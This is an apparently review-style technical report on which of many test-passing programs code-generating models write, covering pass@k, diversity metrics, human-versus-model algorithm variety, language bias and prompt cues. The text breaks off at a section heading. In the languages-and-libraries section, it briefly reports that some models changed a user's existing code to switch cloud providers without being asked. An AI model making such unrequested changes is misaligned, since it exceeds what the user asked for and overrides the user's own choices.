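# Which of several test-passing programs a code model produces, and how feedback training changes it

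## What does it mean for a model to prefer one passing program over another?

A code-generating language model is a large neural network that writes a program from a description in ordinary language, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers and researchers mostly judge the program by running it against a test suite, a list of inputs with their expected outputs. A program passes if it returns the expected output for every input. For most tasks, many different programs would pass, and the model writes one of them. Passing programs can differ in speed, memory use and readability, and sometimes in whether they are correct on inputs outside the suite.

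The Fibonacci function makes a convenient example. It takes a whole number n and returns the nth number of the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, a controlled study of prompt wording, list five ways to compute it:

| Method | How it works | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | The function calls itself for n − 1 and n − 2 and adds the results | O(2ⁿ) | O(n) |
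| Memoised recursion | The same calls, but the program stores each answer and looks it up the next time | O(n) | O(n) |
| Dynamic programming | A loop fills a table from 0 up to n | O(n) | O(n) |
| Two-variable loop | The same loop, keeping only the last two numbers | O(n) | O(1) |
| Matrix exponentiation | The program raises a 2×2 matrix to the nth power by repeated squaring | O(log n) | O(1) |

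O notation describes how the time or memory a program needs grows with n. O(n) means it grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means it doesn't grow. For n up to 20, all five return the right answer too quickly for a user to notice a difference. Naive recursion makes 21,891 function calls at n = 20, which takes milliseconds. At n = 36 it makes about 48 million, while the two-variable loop needs about 35 additions. Narula and colleagues used two stress tests that an ordinary suite with small inputs lacks. One ran programs at n = 36 with a one-second limit, and the other required them to walk through a lopsided tree 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 naive recursive programs, 735 (26.5%) ran into one of these limits.

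### Four ways for two programs to be the same

Two programs can have the same text, character for character. Renaming one variable ends that.

Two passing programs can belong to the same algorithm family, a class of programs that solve a task by the same method. Most people would put two memoised recursions in the same family even if one stores its answers in a dictionary and the other in a list.

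They can have the same behaviour on all inputs, meaning they return the same value for every valid n, given enough time and memory. In this sense, naive recursion behaves exactly like the loop, even though at a billion calls a second it would need more than 36,000 years to return the hundredth Fibonacci number.

And they can have the same behaviour on the tests, which is all that a test suite can establish.

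Two programs with identical text also belong to the same family and behave identically on all inputs, and programs that behave identically on all inputs also behave identically on the tests. These are the only implications among the four kinds of sameness. A memoised recursion with a wrong starting value belongs to the same family as a correct one but returns different numbers. The five methods in the table return the same numbers but belong to five different families. A program can also use the closed formula for Fibonacci numbers, which divides a power of the golden ratio by √5 and rounds to the nearest whole number. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, this program is correct for small n but first fails at n = 79 or earlier, because the number format cannot hold the true value at 79 exactly. It still passes tests that only go up to n = 20.

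A passing program returns the expected output on every test anyone runs on it, while a correct program does what the specification asks on all valid inputs. A model that writes naive recursion where a loop would do has chosen among correct programs. The rounded formula passes the same tests but is incorrect, and its user will eventually get a wrong number.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike on all inputs, so researchers compare their outputs on test inputs instead. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count two programs as equivalent when their outputs agree on every test input. They concede that tests can miss an edge case on which the programs differ, and accept this because the error can only make a model look less varied than it is. That is reasonable for studying variety, but in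 a study of correctness a missed edge case can make a wrong program look right. Test suites can also be small. HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems introduced by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

The boundary between one family and the next is partly a convention. Many textbooks class both memoised recursion and table-filling as "dynamic programming", but they have separate rows above. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) compare solutions at three levels: overall paradigm, technique and data structure. Their test set contains 1,000 pairs of human solutions, which they picked for being unlike each other. Of these pairs, 428 differed in paradigm, 280 shared a paradigm but differed in technique, 212 differed only in data structure, and 80 got identical labels.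 Any claim such as "the model uses three algorithms for this task" therefore depends on the level at which someone counted.

### The preference as a probability distribution

To say that a model prefers one program to another is shorthand for a statement about probabilities, and it implies nothing about wanting. Narula and colleagues write it as

P(a | T, p), for a fixed model M and fixed decoding settings θ,

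where a is an algorithm family, T the task and p the prompt. If a model writes the two-variable loop in 70 of 100 attempts at the Fibonacci task, the estimate of P(loop) for that prompt and those settings is 0.7. The family with the highest probability, when the prompt does not name one, is the model's default solution. All four conditions matter: change the prompt, the model or the settings and there is a new distribution.

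A model's distribution over families comes from its distribution over texts. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a family is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs in it, including those that differ only in variable names, comments or layout. One exact text of the loop can therefore be the most probable single program even though recursion, spread over thousands of texts, has a larger total probability.

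Decoding settings determine how the model's probabilities become text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities first, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the next token decides between a loop and a recursive call, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 makes them 0.9 and 0.1, and 2 makes them roughly 0.63 and 0.37. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature goes to zero, always takes the most probable token. It may miss the most probable program, because a probable first token can lead to improbable later ones. It also doesn't show how close the probabilities were, since it picks the same token whether the split is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

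A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Narula and colleagues sent repeated requests at that setting to five commercial models, typically five for each combination of model, task and prompt. In 936 of 5,674 combinations (16.5%), the replies contained more than one recognisable algorithm family. A small number of repetitions can also miss rare families. A family with a probability of 0.1 will be absent from five independent samples 59% of the time, and from ten samples 35% of the time.

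The distribution also depends on how the developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Chen and colleagues made Codex by further training a general language model on 159 gigabytes of public Python files from GitHub. Many developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In training on test results, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes programs, the developers run them against tests, and the training raises the probability of those that pass. Preference training uses human judgements of which of two outputs is better, either through reinforcement learning (RLHF) or by training directly on the pairs (direct preference optimisation, DPO). In both kinds of feedback training, developers may add a penalty that keeps the model close to its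 starting point, the reference model.

### Why pass@k cannot show the preference

The usual score for code models is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. The direct way to measure it is to draw k programs per task and see whether any passes, but that gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs, count the number c that pass, and compute

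pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures, and one minus it is the chance that at least one passes. With ten programs of which four pass, pass@1 is 0.4, and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64, is too low on average; the formula above is unbiased. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per task and reported k up to 100.

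This formula depends on the programs only through c, the number that pass. Pass@2 is 0.67 if the passing programs are four copies of naive recursion, and it is still 0.67 if they are one each of naive recursion, memoised recursion, a loop and a matrix method. Four copies of the rounded formula also give 0.67 if the tests stop at n = 20.

Pass@k ignores a program's form by design. Earlier work had scored generated code by its textual overlap with a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues objected that overlap cannot account for the many programs that are functionally equivalent to the reference. They also found that, on the same task, overlap scores for correct and incorrect Codex programs covered much the same range. Pass@k is clearly the better measure of whether a model can solve a problem at all, but it doesn't show which solution the model produced.

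Pass@100 also depends on how varied the samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Sampling more randomly makes each program somewhat less likely to pass, but a hundred varied attempts are more likely to include a passing program than a hundred near-copies. A high pass@100 can therefore come with a wide variety of programs, though most of that variety may be among the programs that fail.

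### Instruments for measuring the spread

The most literal approach is to label every program with its family and count the labels. A syntax-tree classifier does this by parsing the program into a tree of its grammatical parts and looking for structures such as a function that calls itself, a loop that fills a table or a caching decorator (a line that tells Python to store a function's results). Narula and colleagues built one for 11 tasks. In a check of 100 programs, 87% of its labels were right. Accuracy ranged from about 95% for walking through a tree to about 82% for parsing arithmetic expressions, and most mistakes confused similar families, such as top-down and bottom-up dynamic programming. They also had a language model label 110 programs. The labels matched exactly on 80; another 17 differed only in how specific they were, 8 were ambiguous, and 5 were real disagreements. An error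 rate of this size is too small to undermine a finding that a family went from 10% to 80%, but large enough to make a shift of five points impossible to interpret. Someone also has to write the classifier's patterns by hand for every new task.

Embedding similarity needs no such patterns. A neural network maps each program to a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two programs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar. Jangra and Muresan took an existing code-embedding model and trained it further on 14,195 pairs of solutions that commercial language models had labelled as algorithmically alike or different. This raised its AUC from 0.686 to 0.727, measured against the pooled judgments of six such models. AUC is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen similar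 pair above a randomly chosen different one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.727 makes the measure usable for averages over a thousand tasks but unreliable for any single pair.

JPlag takes a third route. It is a program that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming coursework. It reduces source code to a sequence of language-specific tokens, which removes names, comments and layout, and looks for matching stretches in two submissions. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, repurpose it for model output. With s(yᵢ, yⱼ) for the JPlag similarity of two programs, between 0 and 1, they define

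JPlag diversity = 1 − the mean of s(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs in the sample.

In one example from Le Bronnec and colleagues, two functions find the largest value in a mixed list but use different variable names. JPlag gives them a similarity of 1.00, while plain word overlap gives 0.45. However, JPlag measures how code is structured and only indirectly which algorithm it uses. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that two programs with the same algorithm can get a low similarity score.

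The Vendi score turns any such table of similarities into an effective number of distinct items. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species shares gives an effective number of species. The recipe for n programs is to write their similarities into an n × n matrix K with ones on the diagonal, divide by n, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. For a valid similarity function these are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for species shares:

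Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The result runs from 1, when all programs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

Suppose a sample of ten Fibonacci programs contains nine loops and one recursion, and similarity is 1 within a family and 0 across families. The similarity matrix then has a 9 × 9 block of ones for the loops, a single one for the recursion, and zeros elsewhere. After division by ten, its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325, so the score is exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38. With five loops and five recursions, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is exactly 2. Both samples contain two families, but the first scores lower because its programs are split unevenly between them.

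JPlag diversity uses the mean over pairs, which is 0.20 for the nine-and-one sample and 0.56 for the five-and-five sample. This mean grows more slowly as the number of families increases. For a large sample split evenly among two, four and eight families, it is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8.

In practice, similarity functions usually return values between 0 and 1, which changes the Vendi score. If a loop and a recursion have a similarity of 0.5 because both begin with the same function header and the same check for small n, the score of the five-and-five sample drops from 2 to about 1.75. Vendi scores based on different similarity functions are therefore not comparable, and the "effective number of programs" is not a count of distinct algorithms.

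Measures of diversity can rank two models in opposite orders, as results from Le Bronnec and colleagues show. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks in two ways, once with a reward for every passing program and once with a reward for a group of samples in which at least one passes. The group-reward model had higher JPlag diversity (0.510 against 0.305) and a higher embedding-based Vendi score (1.77 against 1.24). But when they clustered the same programs by linking any two with a JPlag similarity above 0.7, the group-reward model had a lower effective number of clusters (12.2 against 19.0). The average distance between programs is a different quantity from the number of separate groups, so a model can score higher on one and lower on the other.

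### Sample size changes the score

A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of programs in the sample, and small samples underestimate the score even when it is well below that limit. Suppose a model writes loops with probability 0.9 and recursion with probability 0.1, so that the score for an unlimited sample is 1.38. Two sampled programs are the same kind 82% of the time, for a score of 1, and differ 18% of the time, for a score of 2, so the average score is 1.18. With five programs from the same model, the average is 1.29.

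The number of samples needed depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, prove that for cosine similarity this number grows in proportion to the length of the vectors. In their test on photographs, with vectors of length 768, the score had nearly levelled off at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, which does not correspond to vectors of any finite length, the score was still rising at 20,000. Studies of code typically draw between 5 and 200 programs per task, so their scores are best used to compare samples of equal size. Jangra and Muresan had a median of 25 human solutions per task and 50 from each model. They cut both sets to the size of the smaller one for some comparisons, but not for their main comparison between single models and people.

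Other measures fall as the number of samples grows. Shypula and colleagues first divided the number of distinct programs by the number of samples. If a model produces only two distinct programs, that ratio is 0.2 after ten samples and 0.02 after a hundred. Where sample sizes differed, they switched to a mean over pairs, the share of sample pairs in which the two programs differ. For the 90-to-10 model, this share averages 0.18 at any sample size, although it is noisy in small samples.

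### All outputs, passing outputs, distinct passing outputs

Discarding the programs that fail makes sample sizes differ between models, because a better model produces more programs that pass. It then matters a great deal which set of programs a statistic describes.

Suppose a model writes 20 programs before feedback training. Four pass, each from a different family, and the 16 failures all differ from one another and from the passing programs. After training, 18 of 20 pass, 14 from one family and one each from four others, and the two failures differ from each other and from the rest. If the difference between two programs is 0 when they belong to the same family and 1 otherwise, the mean difference between pairs falls from 1 to 0.52 across all outputs and from 1 to 0.41 among passing programs. But the number of passing families rises from four to five. A report could therefore correctly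 say that training narrowed the model's output or that it widened it, depending on the measure used.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify the form of the input but let the model choose the program's purpose, and drew 32 programs per task from Llama and Tulu models at different stages of training. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning scored lower on embedding-based diversity over all outputs than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, with an effect size of −1.86 (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations). Among valid outputs alone, they also produced more duplicates. But they produced more distinct valid programs per 32 attempts (d = +0.77), because many more of their programs were valid.

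In that study, a program is "valid" if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. The study had no right answers to check against, so its valid programs are not passing programs in this report's sense. It also counts programs as distinct when their outputs differ. On a task such as Fibonacci, where each input has one right answer, all correct programs return the same outputs, so the count would be one. Distinguishing correct solutions to such a task requires a measure based on the code.

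The number of distinct passing programs is the useful figure for someone who draws a hundred programs to pick among the alternatives. If they instead ask once and ship the answer, the shares among passing programs matter more. In the imaginary case above, they would get the majority family 14 times out of 18.

Reversals also occur where tests define success. On a set of competitive-programming problems, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared the group reward with a reward that credits each passing program and adds a bonus for low JPlag similarity, again with Qwen3-8B. The group reward produced higher JPlag diversity over all samples (0.495 against 0.466) but lower diversity among passing programs (0.378 against 0.397). Its programs also passed less often, 13.5% of the time against 20.3%, so more of its added variety was in programs that did not work.

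## Do models favour the solution that is most common in human code?

Suppose 70% of programmers solve a task with a loop and 30% with recursion. A model that wrote the loop 70% of the time would reproduce the human mix, while one that wrote it 98% of the time would exaggerate it. Both models would have the loop as their default solution, so a study that recorded only the default could not distinguish them. The evidence so far suggests that models usually favour the common solution, and use it more often than human programmers do. It is much harder to establish whether they favour it because it is common.

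### Two human solutions to each of a thousand problems

The most direct test is DivAlgo, which Jangra and Muresan published in October 2026. They started from CodeContests+, a collection of 11,690 programming-contest problems with 4.36 million correct human submissions. They kept only the C++ submissions and dropped duplicates, problems without a statement and problems with fewer than 20 solutions. That left 9,193 problems, averaging 176 correct solutions each.

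For every problem, the researchers wanted two solutions that work in different ways. Having a commercial language model compare all the pairs would have cost too much, so they first looked for dissimilar solutions using two cheaper measures, a code-embedding model and a comparison of program dependence graphs, which record which parts of a program control others or pass data to them. This reduced each problem's pool to about 19 solutions. Two small commercial models then judged whether the least similar pairs used different algorithms, and a third model broke ties. This left 7,623 problems, 1,000 of which form the test set. The test set therefore leans towards problems that people solve in more than one way. This matters because a model could hardly show less variety than people on a task that nearly everyone solves the same way.

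The study covers two commercial Gemini models from Google and 22 open-weight models. Each wrote 50 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8, from a prompt that asked only for a correct, efficient solution. Jangra and Muresan counted a program as following one of the two human solutions if the cosine distance between their embeddings was below 0.23. They then compared how common each approach was among a model's programs with how common it was among human submissions. The mean correlation was 0.695, which gives 0.48 when squared, so in a linear fit the human split accounts for roughly half of the variation in the models' split.

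This correlation cannot show whether models reproduce human preferences or exaggerate them. If human shares of 55%, 60% and 65% went with model shares of 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation would still be 1. The diversity scores help because a model that reproduced the human mix would write programs about as varied as those of a group of people, and none of the 24 models came close. The human solutions had a Vendi score (the effective number of distinct programs) of 14.27. The most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though it supplied more programs per problem. At equal sample sizes, on the problems this model could solve, it scored 4.18 and the human solutions scored 13.29, so it had 31% of human diversity. Together with the correlation, these scores fit exaggeration much better than reproduction.

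The models also resemble each other. If each favoured a different approach, mixing the output of all 24 should produce a varied collection. At matched sample size, the mixture scored 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the best single model, but this is still far below the human level. Jangra and Muresan conclude that the models share a bias towards certain algorithms.

### Can one trust a similarity measure that learned from AI labels?

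No human checked whether the programs in each C++ pair were truly different. Jangra and Muresan justify this by citing *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025), in which agreement between human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) once two programs differed by more than 500 character edits. The solutions in CodeContests+ differ by 1,800 or more on average. This is a fair reason, but it means the measure's accuracy figures describe its agreement with other AI models.

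Two checks do not depend on those labels. The first uses 30 pairs of Python programs that Rui Zhang and Zhichao Lu assembled by hand. In six pairs, the programs differ in text but behave alike step by step, such as recursive and iterative versions of the same graph search. Their average similarity was 0.87. In 17 pairs, the programs reach the same result by different behaviour, such as quicksort and bubble sort. Their average was 0.65. In DivAlgo, the average similarity is 0.63 between two human solutions and 0.83 between two programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash. So two human solutions differ about as much as programs that use different algorithms, while two of the model's programs look more like rewrites of one algorithm. This comparison is only a rough guide because the hand-assembled pairs are few and in a different programming language from DivAlgo's.

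The second check, the dependence-graph measure, does not use a language model. The average distance between human solutions was 0.215, compared with 0.114 or less for each of the 24 models. This measure agrees only weakly with the AI judges, but it shows a gap in the same direction, so the gap is unlikely to be an artefact of AI labelling.

The size of the gap between the human and model scores is less certain. The human solutions to a problem come from many people with different coding habits, while each model's programs come from a single source. The measure is somewhat sensitive to style, since it gives 0.87 to two versions of the same search, and this inflates the human score. Jangra and Muresan also do not explain how they chose the 25 or so human solutions per problem from the many more available. Their filter for unlike solutions kept at most 21, so it cannot have produced the whole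 set, but if it influenced the choice, the human score is too high.

The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.695. Random errors in matching programs to approaches would pull the measured value towards zero, while errors that affect human and model programs alike would push it up. For example, if the embedding model placed short, plain programs near the same reference solution whether a human or a model wrote them, the two splits would agree for that reason alone.

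### Counting algorithms instead

Lee and colleagues used a coarser method and got much smaller numbers. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model explain two programs and then decide whether both used the same algorithm. They used these judgments to group all correct solutions to a problem, then computed an effective number of algorithms from the groups' shares. This number equals the Vendi score when any two programs are treated as either identical or completely different. The problems came from two contest sites, AtCoder and Codeforces, through the APPS benchmark.

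| Effective number of algorithms | AtCoder, introductory | AtCoder, interview level | Codeforces, introductory | Codeforces, interview level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 2.08 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.35 |

By this count, people use two or three algorithms per problem, and the two models use 47% to 75% as many. The models also use fewer than people in DivAlgo, but the gap here is smaller. There is no strong reason to prefer either number. When Jangra and Muresan tried the same Llama model as a judge on their own pairs, it did about as well as their embedding model did before its extra training.

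Lee and colleagues inspected solutions by hand and found that most people solve the introductory problems with the same algorithm. A model may therefore agree with the human majority on many easy tasks simply because there is one obvious way to solve them.

Lee and colleagues also compared a base model with the same model after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. On AtCoder's introductory problems, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 1.65 before tuning and 1.54 after, against 2.08 for people, so most of the shortfall existed before tuning. On AtCoder's interview-level problems, the score rose from 1.35 to 1.58 after tuning, and they suggest that tuning encourages exploration on harder tasks. The rise could instead be due to sample size, because the base model solved few of these problems and small samples of correct programs give low scores.

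Combining the solutions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder gave a score of 1.92 on introductory Codeforces problems, compared with 1.72 for the best single model. On the AtCoder problems, the score rose only from 1.55 to 1.56.

### Rare solutions that appear on request

A model that rarely uses an approach may be unable to use it, or may be able to but unlikely to do so unless prompted for it. Jangra and Muresan tried to tell these cases apart using three open-weight models.

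Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 had a modest effect, increasing the Vendi score of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, from 3.83 to 5.31. Verbalized sampling, in which the prompt requests several solutions in one reply, gave 8.88. Iterative prompting, which gives the model its own earlier programs and requests a fundamentally different approach for up to five rounds, did best at 10.97. The share of programs that passed fell only from 76.8% to 74.2%. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from humans and the model, samples of 25 programs reached 70.5% of human diversity. Phi-4, the weakest model, gained much less, rising from 3.33 to 4.31 while its pass rate fell from 31.4% to 24.0%.

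More varied programs may still miss the approaches that people use, so a further experiment measured how often ten programs from Gemma 4 31B covered both human approaches to a problem. In one condition, the prompts named the two approaches. Samples of ten other human solutions served as a ceiling.

| The two human solutions differ in | Plain sampling | Verbalized sampling | Iterative prompting | Approaches named | Other human solutions |
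|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm (such as greedy or dynamic programming) | 28.2% | 50.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 21.8% | 32.2% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure | 10.0% | 17.8% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Jangra and Muresan call the missing strategies latent rather than absent because iterative prompting, which names no algorithm, more than doubled the share of problems on which the model produced both paradigms. The model must already have been able to write those programs. This argument is convincing for paradigms but weaker for data structures, where the model reached 23.3% with the best prompt and people reached 79.6%.

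Naming a paradigm in the prompt had a limited effect. When the prompt named the paradigm that a model already used by default, the share of programs using it rose from 91.5% to 93.8%. When the prompt named the other one, the share more than doubled, from 15.4% to 34.7%, but about two-thirds of programs still did not use the requested paradigm. The models may have reverted to their default, or the less usual method may have been harder to implement. The prompts gave only labels such as "greedy", "prefix_sum" and "vector", without explaining how the method would apply to the problem, so a fuller request could probably raise the share above 34.7%.

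### Languages and libraries

The same question applies to the choice of programming language. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Syme and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks that did not specify a language. On standard benchmarks, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of problems.

Twist and colleagues then asked for the initial code of five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, including a low-latency trading platform and a library for parallel processing. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and JavaScript in eight. No model used Rust, which Twist and colleagues consider suitable for four of the five projects. Whether Python is wrong for a first draft is debatable, but the models' code also conflicted with their own recommendations. GPT-4o mini ranked C++ first and Python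 fifth for the parallel-processing library, then used Python in 99% of its responses. As with the latent algorithms, the model could give the alternative when asked directly.

On contest problems, models favour Python much more than people do. By Jangra and Muresan's count, C++ makes up 39.7% of the solutions in CodeContests+, the two versions of Python together also 39.7%, and Java 20.6%. On its predecessor, CodeContests, the eight models tested by Twist and colleagues each gave a Python solution for at least 94% of problems, a C++ solution for at most 19.5%, and a Java solution for at most 0.5%. Contest habits alone would not predict this preference, so it must have another source. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers choose training data to score highly on benchmarks, most of which use Python.

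The exception was a benchmark whose tasks come from comments on Java methods in public GitHub projects. On these tasks, the two Claude models used Java more often than Python. Perhaps text of this kind usually appears next to Java code in the training data. If so, a model's choice depends on how common a solution is after a particular kind of request, rather than how common it is overall.

Models also tend to choose popular libraries. All eight models used the same three Python libraries most, and they imported the most popular one, NumPy, for 192 problems whose reference solution does not use it. They often used pandas, a library for tabular data, but never Polars, a newer one with similar functions. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Invisible Hand* that seven models mostly favoured Google and Amazon for cloud services, and sometimes changed a user's existing code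 to switch to one of them without being asked.

More recent models seem to use Python less often, at least on large projects. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 existing programs, almost all originally in Rust, Go, C or C++, without access to the source code. The models used Python in 36% of runs when they could choose any language, and in 51% when the rules excluded the original's language. None of the rebuilt programs passed all of its tests, so this is evidence about the models' first choices, not about passing programs. The models also departed from human custom in how they organised code, tending to put everything in a single file with long functions, whereas the median original had 50 code files.

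### Choosing the common option or succeeding with it

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, argue that popular technologies benefit from a feedback loop in which models handle them better, more people therefore use them, and later models are trained on more examples of them. They tested five models on 3,011 problems from the practice site LeetCode in nine languages. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, passed 79.8% of the problems on the first attempt in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Most failures in the two rare languages were programs that did not compile.

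In a second experiment, coding assistants built 17 small applications with six combinations of web frameworks. Well-known combinations such as React with Express usually worked within one to three attempts. Less common ones often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

The prompts in both experiments specified the technology, so the results show how often the models succeeded with it, not whether they would have chosen it. Gu and colleagues also write that the assistants favoured Python and JavaScript where other tools would suit the task better, but these experiments can't show that. Among the larger languages, success doesn't closely follow popularity either. The study ranks popularity by the TIOBE index and the number of GitHub projects. C ranks third on the index and Rust thirteenth, but DeepSeek-V3 passed 67.8% of the time in C and 71.2% in Rust.

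Even so, the success rates matter for any study that looks only at passing programs. If DeepSeek-V3 chose Python and Racket equally often, 79% of its passing programs would still be in Python, given the pass rates above. Similarly, if a model tries two algorithms equally often but makes more mistakes with the one that is rarer in human code, most of the passing programs will use the common one. Jangra and Muresan compute their diversity scores from passing programs, so some of the narrowness they report may come from failed attempts at unusual methods.

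### From popularity to the training corpus

The studies above do not establish that models prefer common solutions because they saw them more often in training. They measure popularity by contest submissions, an index of languages or GitHub stars, none of which directly measures how often a solution appears in a training corpus. A corpus also contains tutorials, lecture notes and many copies of the same published answer, so an approach that few contestants use could appear on hundreds of web pages.

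A harder problem is that one cause may explain both the human and the model preference. People favour simple solutions because they take less thought and leave less room for error. A model may be likely to produce them because they are short and each step follows easily from the one before. DivAlgo also includes only human submissions that the contest site accepted, so an approach that is easy to get right will be overrepresented in both the human solutions and a model's passing programs. This could produce a substantial correlation even if the model had seen the competing approaches equally often.

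When developers have published a model's training corpus, researchers can search it directly. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for the reference solutions to two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python tasks), in two public corpora: the GitHub portion of The Pile (about 95 gigabytes) and 60 gigabytes of Python from The Stack. They moved a window through the files one character at a time and kept the 500 passages closest to each solution by edit distance. They then used a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout to compare these passages with the solution. They did not run the detector on every passage because they estimated that this would take 520,000 processor hours for MBPP and the Python files of The Stack alone.

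The Stack, a corpus of code, contains a complete match for 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of the MBPP ones. StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the top tenth for similarity to code in the corpus, and 22% of those in the bottom tenth.

StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, did better on the MBPP problems whose solutions occur in that corpus than on the rest. Easy problems may have more copies online, so Riddell and colleagues also looked at models trained on The Pile, which contains far fewer of those solutions. These models generally did worse on the same problems than on the rest. So the problems were not just easier, and having similar code in its training data probably helped StarCoderBase.

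This result covers whether a model solves a task, with one reference solution per problem, and not which of two correct solutions it writes. The same design could test that using tasks with two known solutions. A researcher would count the close matches for each solution in both corpora and compare the counts with how often each model writes each solution. Simplicity would be the better explanation if both models preferred the same solution even where their corpora contained the two in opposite proportions, whereas frequency would be if each model's preference matched its own corpus. The count would have to include more than near-copies, because an algorithm family includes thousands of different programs and a search for one version of a loop will miss most of the others.

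## How far does the wording of a request change which correct program appears?

The default solutions in the previous section came from prompts that contained little besides the task. A developer's request usually contains more, such as a line about the project, a list of imports or a system prompt that gives the model a role. Narula and colleagues call these additions cues, and tested whether they change the algorithm a model uses for the same task.

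Eight of the 11 tasks are textbook exercises, such as computing Fibonacci numbers or searching for a word in a text. The other three are closer to everyday work: a cache that discards its least recently used item, a rate limiter for incoming requests, and sums over a moving window. Each prompt combined a fixed task description with one cue, or with none as a baseline. There were 19 types of cue, with several values each. The persona type, for example, could make the model an academic, a competitive programmer, a junior developer or a senior engineer. Five models accessed through commercial APIs (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7) answered each prompt five times. Ten configurations of locally run models answered each prompt once, and two of these also ran at higher temperatures. The 15 configurations produced 46,535 runs in total.

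### One task, five cues

The steering effect of a cue is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ(c, c₀, a) = P(a | T, c, s) − P(a | T, c₀, s),

where a is an algorithm family, T the task, s the unchanged specification, c the cue and c₀ the baseline. If a model uses recursion 50% of the time without a cue and 80% of the time with one, the steering effect on recursion is +30 percentage points.

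The clearest example is a function that lists the values in a binary tree in order. A recursive program calls itself on the left and right branches of each node. A program with an explicit stack keeps its own list of nodes to return to. Morris traversal avoids both by temporarily rewiring the tree's links, so it needs almost no extra memory. With all 15 configurations pooled, the 35 runs per cue came out as follows:

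| Cue | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Readability | 89% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Correctness | 31% | 69% | 0% | 100% |
| Speed | 0% | 97% | 3% | 100% |
| Memory | 0% | 34% | 66% | 100% |

Compared with no cue, the readability cue raises the use of recursion by about 34 points and the memory cue lowers it by 54. The two cues differ by 89 points, and every program passed.

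The pooled shares, including the 54% baseline, combine models with different defaults, so they do not describe any single model. In a follow-up with 20 runs per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each used recursion in all 20 runs both with no cue and with the readability cue, and Morris traversal in all 20 with the memory cue.

The memory cue was an instruction to minimise memory use, as the code would run on embedded devices with very little RAM. A human programmer given that instruction would probably avoid recursion too. It counts as a cue only because it leaves the function's inputs and outputs unchanged, and a model that ignored it would be a worse assistant.

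### The average effect, and how much of it is noise

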